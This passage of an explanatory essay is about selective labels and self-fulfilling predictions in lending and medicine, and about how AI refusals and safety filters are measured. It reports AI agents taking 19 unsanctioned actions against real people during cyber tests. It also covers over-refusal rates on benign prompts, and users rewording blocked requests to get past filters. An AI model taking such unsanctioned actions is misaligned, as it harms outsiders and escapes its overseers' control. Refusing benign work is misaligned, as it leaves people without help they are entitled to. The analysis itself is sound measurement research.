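Outside evidence can correct the first figure. If a trial has shown that the treatment prevents three quarters of deteriorations, the 10 that still happened are the remaining quarter, so 40 would have happened without treatment. The second figure can't be corrected this way, because withdrawing life support kills patients whether or not they would have recovered. The 100 deaths are therefore consistent with any number of possible recoveries from 0 to 100.

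### One more inquiry on the file

Credit scores can also be self-fulfilling, because a low score can lead to a more expensive loan or no loan, and either can push a borrower closer to default. This is hard to measure because people with low scores default more often anyway, and repayment records don't distinguish the defaults a score predicted from those it caused. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found a quirk in how scores are calculated that helps to separate the two.

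When someone applies for credit, the lender requests their credit report, and the request goes on file as an inquiry. Several inquiries can lower a score. Borrowers comparing offers generate several at once, so scoring companies count inquiries made close together as one. VantageScore 4.0 does this for inquiries within 14 days, according to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*. FICO's scores now use 45 days for student loans, car loans and mortgages, but an earlier version used 14, according to FICO's *A Better Way to Treat Inquiries*.

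Under a 14-day rule, two inquiries count as one if they fall within 14 days of each other and as two otherwise. Borrowers just outside the limit therefore get lower scores than borrowers just inside it, though their credit reports are otherwise alike. Duarte and Fonseca compared these two groups, using a method called regression discontinuity. If the default rate jumps at the limit, the lower score is the likely cause, since nothing else about the borrowers should change abruptly from one day to the next. The comparison would mislead if careful borrowers knew the rule and hurried to make their second inquiry in time, because those just inside the limit would then be safer to begin with.

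An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not affect default among people with clean records. Among people with prior derogatories, which are marks on the file from past credit problems, default rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years, or about three more defaults for every 100 people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, advises in *What kind of credit inquiry has no effect on my credit score?* that a single inquiry has little impact on a score. Five points is a small drop, but it had large consequences for people with past credit problems.

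One likely reason for the difference is that people with clean records tend to have scores far from lenders' cut-offs, where five points change nothing. Someone with old arrears is more likely to be near a cut-off or a score at which the interest rate changes. The result applies most directly to people who seek credit more than once in about two weeks, some of whom may need money badly. Five points might matter less to someone with the same file who isn't looking for a loan.

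For the people with past problems, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If 40% of those with low scores in this group defaulted and 20% of those with higher scores did, the scores themselves would cause at least 2.6 points of the 20-point gap. At most 17.4 points would reflect differences in risk that the scores had detected.

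Another study reports a much larger effect. Its abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, describes borrowers of similar risk on an online lending marketplace whose scores diverged after a regulatory change in March 2020. A score one standard deviation higher cut the default rate over the following year by 76%. The two estimates are hard to compare because a standard deviation is far more than five points and that year began with the pandemic, but in both studies higher scores reduced defaults.

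### Why causing defaults can improve a score's marks

Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company that aims for accurate forecasts would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one that aims to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because the second aim "rewards the score for the defaults it causes".

For example, a lender might have 100 borrowers with low scores and 100 with high scores. If scores had no effect, 30 of the low group and 10 of the high group would default. Because low scores bring worse terms, 33 of the low group default instead. The lender's forecasts match each group's actual default rate in both cases.

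| | Defaults, low scores | Defaults, high scores | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have no effect | 30 | 10 | 0.656 | 0.150 |
| Low scores cause 3 defaults | 33 | 10 | 0.670 | 0.156 |

The AUC, which measures separation, improves because all three extra defaulters already had low scores. The Brier score, which measures forecast error, gets worse because individual outcomes are harder to forecast in a group where 33% default than in one where 30% do. Uncertainty about each borrower is greatest when the default rate is 50%.

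This protection fails if a group already defaults at a rate above 50%, because extra defaults then make its members easier to forecast and improve the Brier score too. The model that labelled 100 patients hopeless is the extreme case. Its accuracy was perfect because all 100 died.

Lenders and researchers commonly compare scorecards by AUC or the Gini coefficient, so the comparisons of reject inference methods at Experian, Crédit Agricole and Monedo could not distinguish defaults that an existing score had caused from those it had only predicted. Tests for bias can't distinguish them either. VantageScore checks whether people with similar scores have similar default rates and reports no statistical bias against any protected group. Suppose two groups have the same score and both default at 30%, but one would have defaulted at 25% without the score's effect. The groups would pass the test,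 although the score had harmed only one of them.

The choice of inquiry window shows the same problem on a smaller scale. FICO says it moved from 14 days to 45 because the data supported it. Too short a window would penalise people shopping for a rate and make the count of inquiries slightly less predictive. But when FICO studied this, the 14-day rule was already lowering the scores of people who shopped for longer. If those lower scores caused some defaults, the short window looked more predictive in the data than it was. The case for the longer window is therefore, if anything, stronger than it appeared from FICO's figures.

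### Judging recovery after doctors stop treatment

Doctors treating patients who remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest have to judge whether the brain is likely to recover. If they think recovery is unlikely, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support. The patient's death then appears to confirm the judgment, a problem that resuscitation researchers call the self-fulfilling prophecy.

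Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one large medical centre in the north-eastern United States between 2010 and 2022. They counted the outcome as known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, some with severe disability, and 342 did not recover. The outcome under continued treatment was unknown for the other 1,429. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before the outcome was clear.

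With continued treatment, the recovery rate for the whole group would have been between 29%, if none of the 1,429 patients had recovered, and 86%, if all of them had. Recording all of these patients as failures, as earlier researchers have done, is like labeling all rejected loan applicants bad. A model fitted to those labels will mostly predict when doctors tend to stop treatment.

Extrapolating from the patients with known outcomes errs in the opposite direction. The study's figures imply that, in the most severe category of coma, where patients had lost brainstem reflexes, about 300 patients had known outcomes and about 950 had unknown ones. About 63 of the 300, or 21%, recovered. If outcomes were missing at random within this category, about 200 of the 950 would have recovered with continued treatment. But patients who stay in a coma usually have treatment withdrawn, which makes their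 outcomes unknown, while patients who wake up stay in the known group. The 21% is therefore probably too high, and it is impossible to tell by how much from the hospital's records.

Shen and colleagues used specialists' opinions in place of the missing outcomes. In an earlier study led by Jonathan Elmer, one of the four researchers, experts had read anonymised summaries of these cases. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Each case received three to five ratings. More than half of the ratings were in the lowest two steps, meaning no chance or a chance of at most 1%.

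The researchers turned each rating into a probability, usually the top of its range, and averaged the ratings for each patient. They then trained a neural network to minimise

error on known outcomes + λ × average of (forecast − expert average)²,

where the second term covers only the patients with unknown outcomes. With λ at 0, the model ignores the experts. A larger λ pulls its forecasts for these patients towards the experts' opinions. The researchers could also give extra weight to the 342 known failures, which makes the model more pessimistic in general. They tested every model on patients it had not been trained on, and for comparison they trained gradient boosting models on the same nine clinical characteristics.

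| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Gradient boosting, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Gradient boosting, expert averages as extra labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
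| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The five models have nearly the same AUC, but families would hear very different prognoses depending on which one was used. Predictions from the models trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' by about 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they were much more optimistic. The strongly adjusted network's predictions differed by about 5 points.

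Adjusting the network to reach this agreement made it less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. Sixty-eight per cent of those patients recovered, so forecasting 68% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.218. The strongly adjusted network scored 0.407 and the moderately adjusted one 0.230, both worse. They gave low chances to people who woke up. If doctors had relied on such forecasts, they might have withdrawn treatment from some of those people, and the deaths would have counted as correct predictions. Using the experts' averages as extra labels for gradient boosting was a milder compromise, with a Brier score of 0.173.

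These results don't show which model is best for the 1,429 patients. A model can agree with the experts and still be wrong, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to have found the true chances of recovery. The experts may be better informed than the models, since they read case summaries and the models had only nine characteristics. But they may also have formed their expectations in hospitals where patients like these were rarely treated for long enough to recover, in which case a model that copies them would repeat the self-fulfilling prophecy. The experts sometimes disagreed about whether a patient's chance was above or below 1%, a level that matters in decisions about continuing treatment. The strongest adjustment lowered the forecasts for nearly all patients, including those whom every expert had put above 1%.

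Comparing doctors might provide evidence that doesn't depend on opinion. Shen and colleagues note that physicians and hospitals differ in their decisions to continue treatment. In principle, an analyst could start from the doctors who continue treatment longest, as Kleinberg and colleagues started from the most lenient bail judges. But New York assigned defendants to whichever judge was on duty, while patients reach a hospital for reasons that may affect their chances. This study also covers only one hospital.

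### Heart patients whom nobody tested

Models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, have a problem closer to the lender's. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, by catheterisation (threading a tube into the arteries), and only in patients they already suspect of having it. Unlike withdrawing life support, not testing does not change the patient's illness, but it leaves no diagnosis to record.

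Medical statisticians have long called this *verification bias*. The usual reference is a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on tests whose results doctors check only in some patients. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a cheap test detects 70 of them. Doctors send all 70 for the definitive procedure, but only 10 of the 30 whom the test missed. The test then appears to have caught 88% of the 80 confirmed cases, although it caught only 70% of all 100.

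Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that the bias can cause worse problems than making a model look better than it is. They used emergency department records from a US hospital, with 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

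For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, a major cardiac event within 30 days, because a missed coronary syndrome often leads to one. These patients were still at risk, as 12.7% of their visits were followed by such an event. The three models had AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478 on this group, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On average, patients the models rated as safer were more likely to have an event.

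The explanation lies in why doctors test patients whose ECGs look normal. Suppose a form of the disease doesn't show on an ECG and affects 100 of every 1,000 patients, whether their ECGs look normal or abnormal. Of every 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 80 of the 100 who have it, because of their symptoms or blood results, and 45 of the 900 who don't. Of every 1,000 with abnormal ECGs, they test 90 of the 100 who have it and 720 of the 900 who don't.

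| | Tested | Diseased, among tested | Untested | Diseased, among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with normal ECGs | 125 | 80 (64%) | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 1,000 with abnormal ECGs | 810 | 90 (11%) | 190 | 10 (5.3%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is a sign of this disease. That association holds among tested patients, but it reverses among untested patients, and in the whole population the ECG does not predict the disease. Adding more data from tested patients would only reinforce the error.

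Schubert and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that this reversal can happen without any fitting error. They calculated scores from a model that gave the exact risk of every tested patient. When doctors' tests were highly targeted and 70% of cases were invisible to the model, its AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38. The AUC stayed above chance when less than about 35% to 40% of cases were invisible. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested, calculated from the ECG alone, did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chances did, but those depended on symptoms that the model lacked. Reweighting fails for lenders in the same way when loan officers act on facts that are not in the file.

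The researchers then trained a separate model for each kind of coronary syndrome, using ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone angiography (imaging of the arteries). They evaluated the models on the untested American patients. The model trained to find fully or almost fully blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scored tenth of patients to 30.5% in the highest-scored tenth. The model trained on unstable angina, a loss of blood flow without detectable damage to the heart, had an AUC of 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% in its lowest-scored tenth to 5.7% in its highest. A model trained on all the kinds together had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance, and event rates were high among both its lowest- and highest-scored patients.

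These results fit the explanation, but not perfectly. Some heart attacks without the classic ECG sign leave a normal tracing, yet the model trained on heart attacks of this kind still had an AUC of 0.680. The Chongqing data may also have contributed to the reversal for unstable angina. More than a fifth of the ECGs that the model learned to tell apart from unstable angina came from patients with heart attacks, so it may partly have learned to give high scores to anyone who didn't look like a heart attack. Whatever the cause, the model's AUC among tested patients gave little sign of the clear reversal among untested patients. When Schubert and colleagues checked the model on American patients who had undergone catheterisation, its AUC was 0.486, about as good as chance.

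If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to test, the model's scores would determine which patients had test results to check it against. A patient with a low score would go untested and undiagnosed, and the missing diagnosis would look like a correct forecast.

### When the model changes the people it predicts

Computer scientists study these effects under the name *performative prediction*. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues defined it by replacing the usual fixed population with one that depends on the model. If a model θ is in use, the people it then meets follow a distribution D(θ), and its real error is

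J(θ) = the average error of θ over people drawn from D(θ).

A model that does best on last year's data may do badly once people and institutions respond to it. The usual remedy is to retrain repeatedly on the latest data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the population that results from its use gives the same model.

Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default if the lender forecast no risk, and the default rate rises by a quarter of the forecast because a higher forecast brings a higher interest rate. The lender forecasts 20% and sees 25% default. It raises its forecast to 25% and sees 26.25%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at about 26.7%. The lender's checks now show that the forecast matches the result, although a quarter of the defaults happen only because of the forecast.

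A stable forecast does not necessarily minimize the lender's own measure of error. In this example, a forecast of 15% would produce a default rate of 23.75%. The forecast would be almost nine points too low, but its Brier score would be 0.189, against 0.196 at the stable point, because fewer people would default. This is a version of Duarte and Fonseca's point about scorers who aim for accuracy. A bank that chose the 15% forecast would have trouble explaining to its validators why it used a forecast it knew was too low.

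Repeated retraining does not always produce a stable forecast. Suppose the alert flags the same 100 patients, but doctors treat them only if the forecast risk is above 20%. The model forecasts 40%, doctors treat everyone, and 10 deteriorate. After retraining, it forecasts 10%, so doctors treat no one and 40 deteriorate. The next version forecasts 40% again, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the population responds mildly and smoothly enough to changes in the model. A fixed threshold for action can break that condition.

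Their result also assumes that the analyst sees everyone's outcome after each round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, a lender sees repayment only for applicants who score above its threshold, and it retrains its model on those applicants.

They show how far this can go wrong with an example in which the model does not affect whether anyone repays. All the applicants would repay. Ninety per cent belong to one group and ten per cent to another, and the only scoring rule available can either treat both groups alike or favour the smaller one. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, retraining would lead it to treat both alike. But if it starts out favouring the smaller group at all, it accepts only that group and sees all of them repay. Each retraining then pushes the rule as far in their favour as it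 will go, and the forecast for the other 90% keeps falling, although all of them would have repaid. Stripe's second fraud model, trained on the transactions the first had let through, went wrong in a similar way.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the data. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repayment and trains the model against the less favourable possibility, while using real outcomes for accepted applicants. They prove that a lender that retrains this way stays within a fixed distance of the stable model it would have reached if it could see every outcome. This distance is smaller when the lender accepts more people and when the limits are closer together.

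Limits of 0% and 100% are always valid but wide, like the worst-case bounds on the 1,000 applicants. To narrow them, the researchers assume that similar people repay at similar rates. If the chance of repayment can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants, and one type of accepted applicant repays 80% of the time, then a rejected applicant two units away from that type has at least a 50% chance of repaying. Each earlier model that accepted different people adds more applicants to compare with, so the limits tighten over time.

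In a simulation based on FICO score data, 100,000 people applied in each of 400 rounds, and their credit scores rose or fell depending on the lender's decisions. The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants shrank to about 8 percentage points. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative, including retraining only on accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator was far off, as one had been with Monedo's data.

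The assumed 15 points came from the simulation's own design. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender that rejects everyone below a threshold cannot learn the figure from the people it accepts. The method did tolerate a wrong figure, since setting it 50% too high left the error unchanged at 0.336 and moved the model only slightly further from the stable one. In one test, they estimated the figure from a small set of applicants accepted at random, as in the experiment with the 40 loans.

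The main simulation also assumes that a person's chance of repaying depends on their characteristics and not directly on the model. The lender's decisions can change someone's credit score, but two people with the same characteristics have the same chance of repaying whatever model is in use. The researchers separately treat the case where the model affects repayment directly. Duarte and Fonseca's borrowers fit that case, because counting the extra inquiry led some of them to default even though their credit reports stayed the same. Accepting 40 rejected applicants at random would show the lender how often such people default on its terms, including any defaults the terms cause. To count those defaults separately, the lender would have to vary the score or the terms among people with identical files, as the 14-day rule happened to do.

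## Requests that AI assistants refuse or block

A lender that makes forty loans at random learns which borrowers repay, but a company that lets its AI assistant answer a risky question rarely learns what the user did with the answer. If the assistant refuses, there is no answer to misuse, so nobody can tell whether the refusal prevented any harm.

An assistant can turn down a request in two ways. The model may decline because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter, called a classifier, may score the conversation and stop the reply. Anthropic uses both for its Claude models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, a request that the filters block goes on most interfaces to an older, weaker model, which answers instead.

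Suppose someone asks how a toxin attacks the nervous system and a filter blocks the reply. The user may be a student, a doctor or somebody who wants to poison a relative. A reviewer can read the request later and decide whether it broke the developer's rules, but can't tell from the request alone whether an answer would have led to harm, because that depends on what the user would have done.

### What remains on file

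A blocked request usually stays on file, so a reviewer can check it against the rules as easily as one that got through. Similarly, lenders can check any rejected application for a court judgment.

When a filter blocks a request, the developer can often recover the missing reply by running the same model on the same request in-house with the filter off. A lender has no similar way to find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. The user's next messages are harder to recover because they would have depended on the missing reply.

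Some researchers fill that gap with simulated users. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) applies the idea to social networks. A language model is given a personality and a memory of past moderation, and writes the posts that such a user might have written under different moderation. The researchers wanted an uncensored model because one trained to refuse toxic posts would have hidden some of the outcomes they were studying. This method is the counterpart of extrapolation in credit, and its results depend on how closely the simulated users match real ones.

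Nobody can reconstruct what a user would have done offline if the assistant had answered, but reviewers can use the records to estimate how often the filter was wrong. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests and its filter blocks 500. Reviewers read all 500 and decide that 150 broke the rules and 350 did not. They also read a random 10,000 of the requests that got through and find one that broke the rules, which suggests that the filter missed about 100 in all.

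| Question | Answer from the records |
|---|---|
| What share of blocked requests broke the rules? | 30% |
| What share of allowed requests did the filter block? | 0.035% |
| What share of rule-breaking requests did it block? | About 60% (95% range roughly 21% to 98%) |
| How many of the 500 blocked requests would have led to harm? | Between 0 and 500 |

The range in the third row is wide because it depends on a single missed request. The reviewers can narrow it by reading more, but this does not narrow the worst-case bounds in the last row.

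The reviewers can also be wrong. Anthropic often uses a language model to grade real traffic, which protects users' privacy and makes large samples practical. If the grader and the filter learned from the same written rules, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

### What the published rates measure

Developers publish several easily confused kinds of refusal and false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran it on real traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that takes little compute passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a more thorough second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The paper defines this flag rate as the proportion of queries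 refused.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's company post about the same system, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper's figure counts flags on all requests, harmless or harmful, which comes to 500 flags per million requests. The post's wording would be accurate if almost every flag were a false alarm. Otherwise, 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, since the filter can't have blocked more harmless requests than it blocked in total.

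The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. The post reports an 87% drop from the original filters' 0.38%. The paper lists 0.073% for what it calls the last generation, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The 0.38% was itself uncertain, because Anthropic reported that the original filters did not raise refusals on its consumer traffic by a statistically significant amount.

For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested the model on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model declined none of these prompts without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app, and 0.34% with those instructions. On prompts that clearly broke the rules, it avoided helping in 94.67% of cases without the instructions and 99.53% with them.

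Anthropic ran these tests with its production filters off, so a model can score 0% for refusing benign requests even if the filters block a biologist's work.

| Published figure | Requests it covers | Who judged them against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter flags 0.05% | A month of traffic to Sonnet 4.5 | No one, since the figure counts every flag |
| Fable 5.1 declines 0% or 0.34% of benign prompts | Test prompts, with filters off | Anthropic, in compiling the test |
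| Fable 5.1 avoids helping with 94.67% or 99.53% of harmful prompts | Test prompts, with filters off | Anthropic, in compiling the test and grading replies |
| Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did | Traffic to two earlier models | A language model applying Anthropic's policy |
| Biology requests sent to a weaker model fall by about 85% | Anthropic's own testing across its products | No one, since the figure counts every such request |

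All five figures measure either how often a model or filter acts or how well its actions match the rules, but not what users did or would have done.

One of Anthropic's own examples shows that a reply that breaks a rule may still help the user. A user asked for the dose of a drug to inject. The model declined to name a dose, then gave specific advice on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and it counted many replies like this as failures because they gave procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Such a reply may have protected a real user from an infection or helped him to inject. The grade is a sound record of what the reply contained in either case.

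### Blocks that the developer intends

Whether a blocked request counts as a false alarm also depends on what the developer means to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) defines a false positive as the filter firing on content outside its intended scope. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the filter. In August it narrowed the filter to allow most everyday health and teaching questions. The filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon.

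Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 biology requests, of which 600 are questions about lab results and symptoms, 390 come from drug developers and 10 come from people who want a weapon. Under Anthropic's definition, the filter makes 600 false alarms, and the 390 requests from drug developers count as correct blocks. If the AI developer could see what people went on to do, it might count 990 false alarms. Both counts are valid, but a reader who takes 600 as the number of people refused unnecessarily will underestimate that number by more than a third.

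Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. If that is true and users ask the same things as before, the 85% fall means that most of the biology requests blocked at launch were ones the company now considers acceptable to answer.

Anthropic also knowingly blocks some requests that its rules allow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", in which the filters stop some probably benign requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A lender does much the same when it sets its cut-off a little high. Neither Anthropic nor the lender sees what the people in the margin would have done.

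Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. The second most dangerous category includes testing a client's network by breaking into it. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The filter's input is the conversation, which may contain neither fact. A security consultant and an attacker can send the same words, just as two loan applicants with identical files can have different prospects of repaying. Anthropic currently blocks both requests, and both blocks are correct under its own rules.

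These rates affect what customers pay. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before any reply, in the categories, including biology, where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. A drug developer charged for a blocked question may not expect the block to count as correct.

Refusals also change what people ask. After the June launch, biologists who encountered the filter may have stopped bringing their work to Fable 5, in which case later traffic would understate demand. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in its test of defensive coding by sampling requests to two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but people who chose those models may differ from those who would have used Fable 5.

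### When refusals drop out of a test score

Refusals can distort tests even when the developer isn't trying to measure consequences, because a refused question has no answer to mark. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, tested three Claude models on screening both toxin and benign biological sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, respectively.

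Leaving these refusals out of the score treats them as missing at random, but the models refuse toxins far more often than non-toxins. Suppose Opus 4.8 sees 1,000 toxins, refuses 764 of them and raises an alarm on 20 of the remaining 236. Its detection rate is 8% (20 of 236) if the analyst leaves out the refusals and 78% (784 of 1,000) if she counts them as alarms. The 20 is invented, but the study found a gap of about this size between the two rates.

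Neither score is clearly right. According to the study, a link between refusals and danger doesn't show that the model examined the sequences. It may have refused because the topic looked risky. Counting refusals as alarms also means Sonnet 5 raises a false alarm on at least 37.6% of the benign sequences, which would make it a poor screener. It is sensible to report the refusals separately and give both scores.

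*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines a similar gap in tests for bias. A rule that searched for refusal phrases flagged 67 answers in one set, and a coder who did not know which model had written them confirmed 63 as refusals. In a second set, all 91 flagged answers were refusals. Every confirmed refusal came from one model, Llama 3.1. A bias score based on the content of answers would therefore leave out some of Llama's behaviour but none of the other models'. It would also miss any difference in how often Llama refused for different nationalities.

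The hand check was possible because a refusal is text that anyone can read. So is a request that breaks the rules, which is why both studies could measure the size of the problem.

### Running a filter without letting it block

Anthropic's researchers tested the weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where the filter scores real conversations and logs what it would have blocked but doesn't stop anything. This is the closest match to Stripe's deliberate acceptance. It goes further because the new filter lets through every request it would have blocked, although the model itself may still decline.

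A log-only month shows how often the filter would fire and, if reviewers read the flagged conversations, how often it would misapply the rules. It also preserves the replies and follow-up messages that a live filter would have cut off. Follow-up messages can reveal a lot about a user's purpose. For example, a user who asks about a toxin and then asks for help with exam revision is probably a student. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the flag rate from its log-only month but not what the flagged users did next.

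When a payment turns out to be fraud, Stripe gets a complaint from the cardholder. The developer gets no such notice, during the month or after it, when someone misuses an answer. The misuse may surface months later in a police investigation, or never, and it may be impossible to trace to a conversation. If the developer records no harm from the flagged conversations, it can't tell whether there was none or whether it missed some.

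Even with perfect reporting, measuring rare harms takes very large samples. If a developer let 3,000 flagged requests through and none led to harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be about one in 1,000. An assistant that receives a million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them would flag 500 a day. If it let them all through, a harm rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one harmful outcome every two days.

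The losses also differ, because Stripe could set a monthly budget for fraud when each bad payment cost a known sum, but a developer can't budget for an attack with a biological weapon. Releasing blocked requests at random makes more sense inside the safety margin, where Anthropic already believes that the requests are benign and a mistake would probably do less harm. It would test that belief, as far as later messages reveal the truth.

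### Testing with the filters off

Developers also switch the filters off in a closed setting and measure what the model can do. Credit has no exact equivalent, because a lender can't learn about repayment without making real loans. Anthropic obtained all the cybersecurity results in the September system card this way, using Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

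Such tests show what the blocked reply might have contained. They help developers decide which subjects a filter should cover, since a model can't help anyone with a task it can't do itself. They don't show how many users would ask for the attack, or how many of those users could carry it out. A model with a high score might cause no harm, for example if everyone who asks is a security engineer.

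Closed tests carry their own risks when the setting isn't fully closed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Between the closed test and general release, developers admit selected people. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life scientists looser biology filters, and another for cybersecurity professionals. Its 2025 safeguards plan described how it was already allowing some users past its filters. This is similar to a loan officer's decision to accept a low-scoring applicant because of facts that are not in the file. It is a sensible way to serve people with good reasons to ask. But even if no verified scientist ever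 misuses an answer, the developer learns little about the unverified people whose requests it still blocks, because verification is meant to pick out those least likely to do harm.

### Where refused users could go instead

To get an equivalent of credit bureau records, an AI developer would have to match a refused user with the same person's account at another company. The developer would then see another conversation but still not its consequences. Matching accounts would also raise harder privacy questions than sharing loan records does, because conversations can contain almost anything.

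A developer can see what users do on its own service after a refusal, without outside help. Anthropic tells users whose requests to Fable 5 or 5.1 were blocked that they can edit the message and try again, or send it to a less capable model. A user who adds that he is a nurse checking a patient's medicines gives the filter context it lacked, though the claim may be false.

In a related check in June 2026, Anthropic reviewed a report in which Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate one. It confirmed that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's answers had not revealed any special ability.

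Checking whether other AI models answer a refused request gives limited evidence about harm. If anyone can get the same answer elsewhere, refusing to give it prevents little. In lending terms, the check shows that other lenders would have accepted the applicant, but not how the loan would have turned out. Someone refused by one assistant may also give up, which the check can't detect.

The same reasoning applies when a weaker model answers a request in place of a stronger one. Anthropic says its filters fired consistently across all the cyber tests it ran, so Fable 5.1 performs on those tasks almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. The hidden outcome is the difference between what users would have done with the stronger answer and what they did with the weaker one. A bank has the same problem when it offers an applicant a smaller loan instead of refusing.

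### A trial with a harmless virus

Researchers can't ethically give people an answer that could help cause a disaster just to see what happens. They can instead test whether AI helps people do a harmless task that needs similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

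The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a modified virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors did not know who was in which group. The AI models ran without safety filters, so participants could get answers that a public product might have blocked.

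Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. By a standard calculation, the data are consistent with AI lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points or raising it by about 7.

Other results lean slightly towards AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the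 wrong materials.

The trial was too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the completion rate in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

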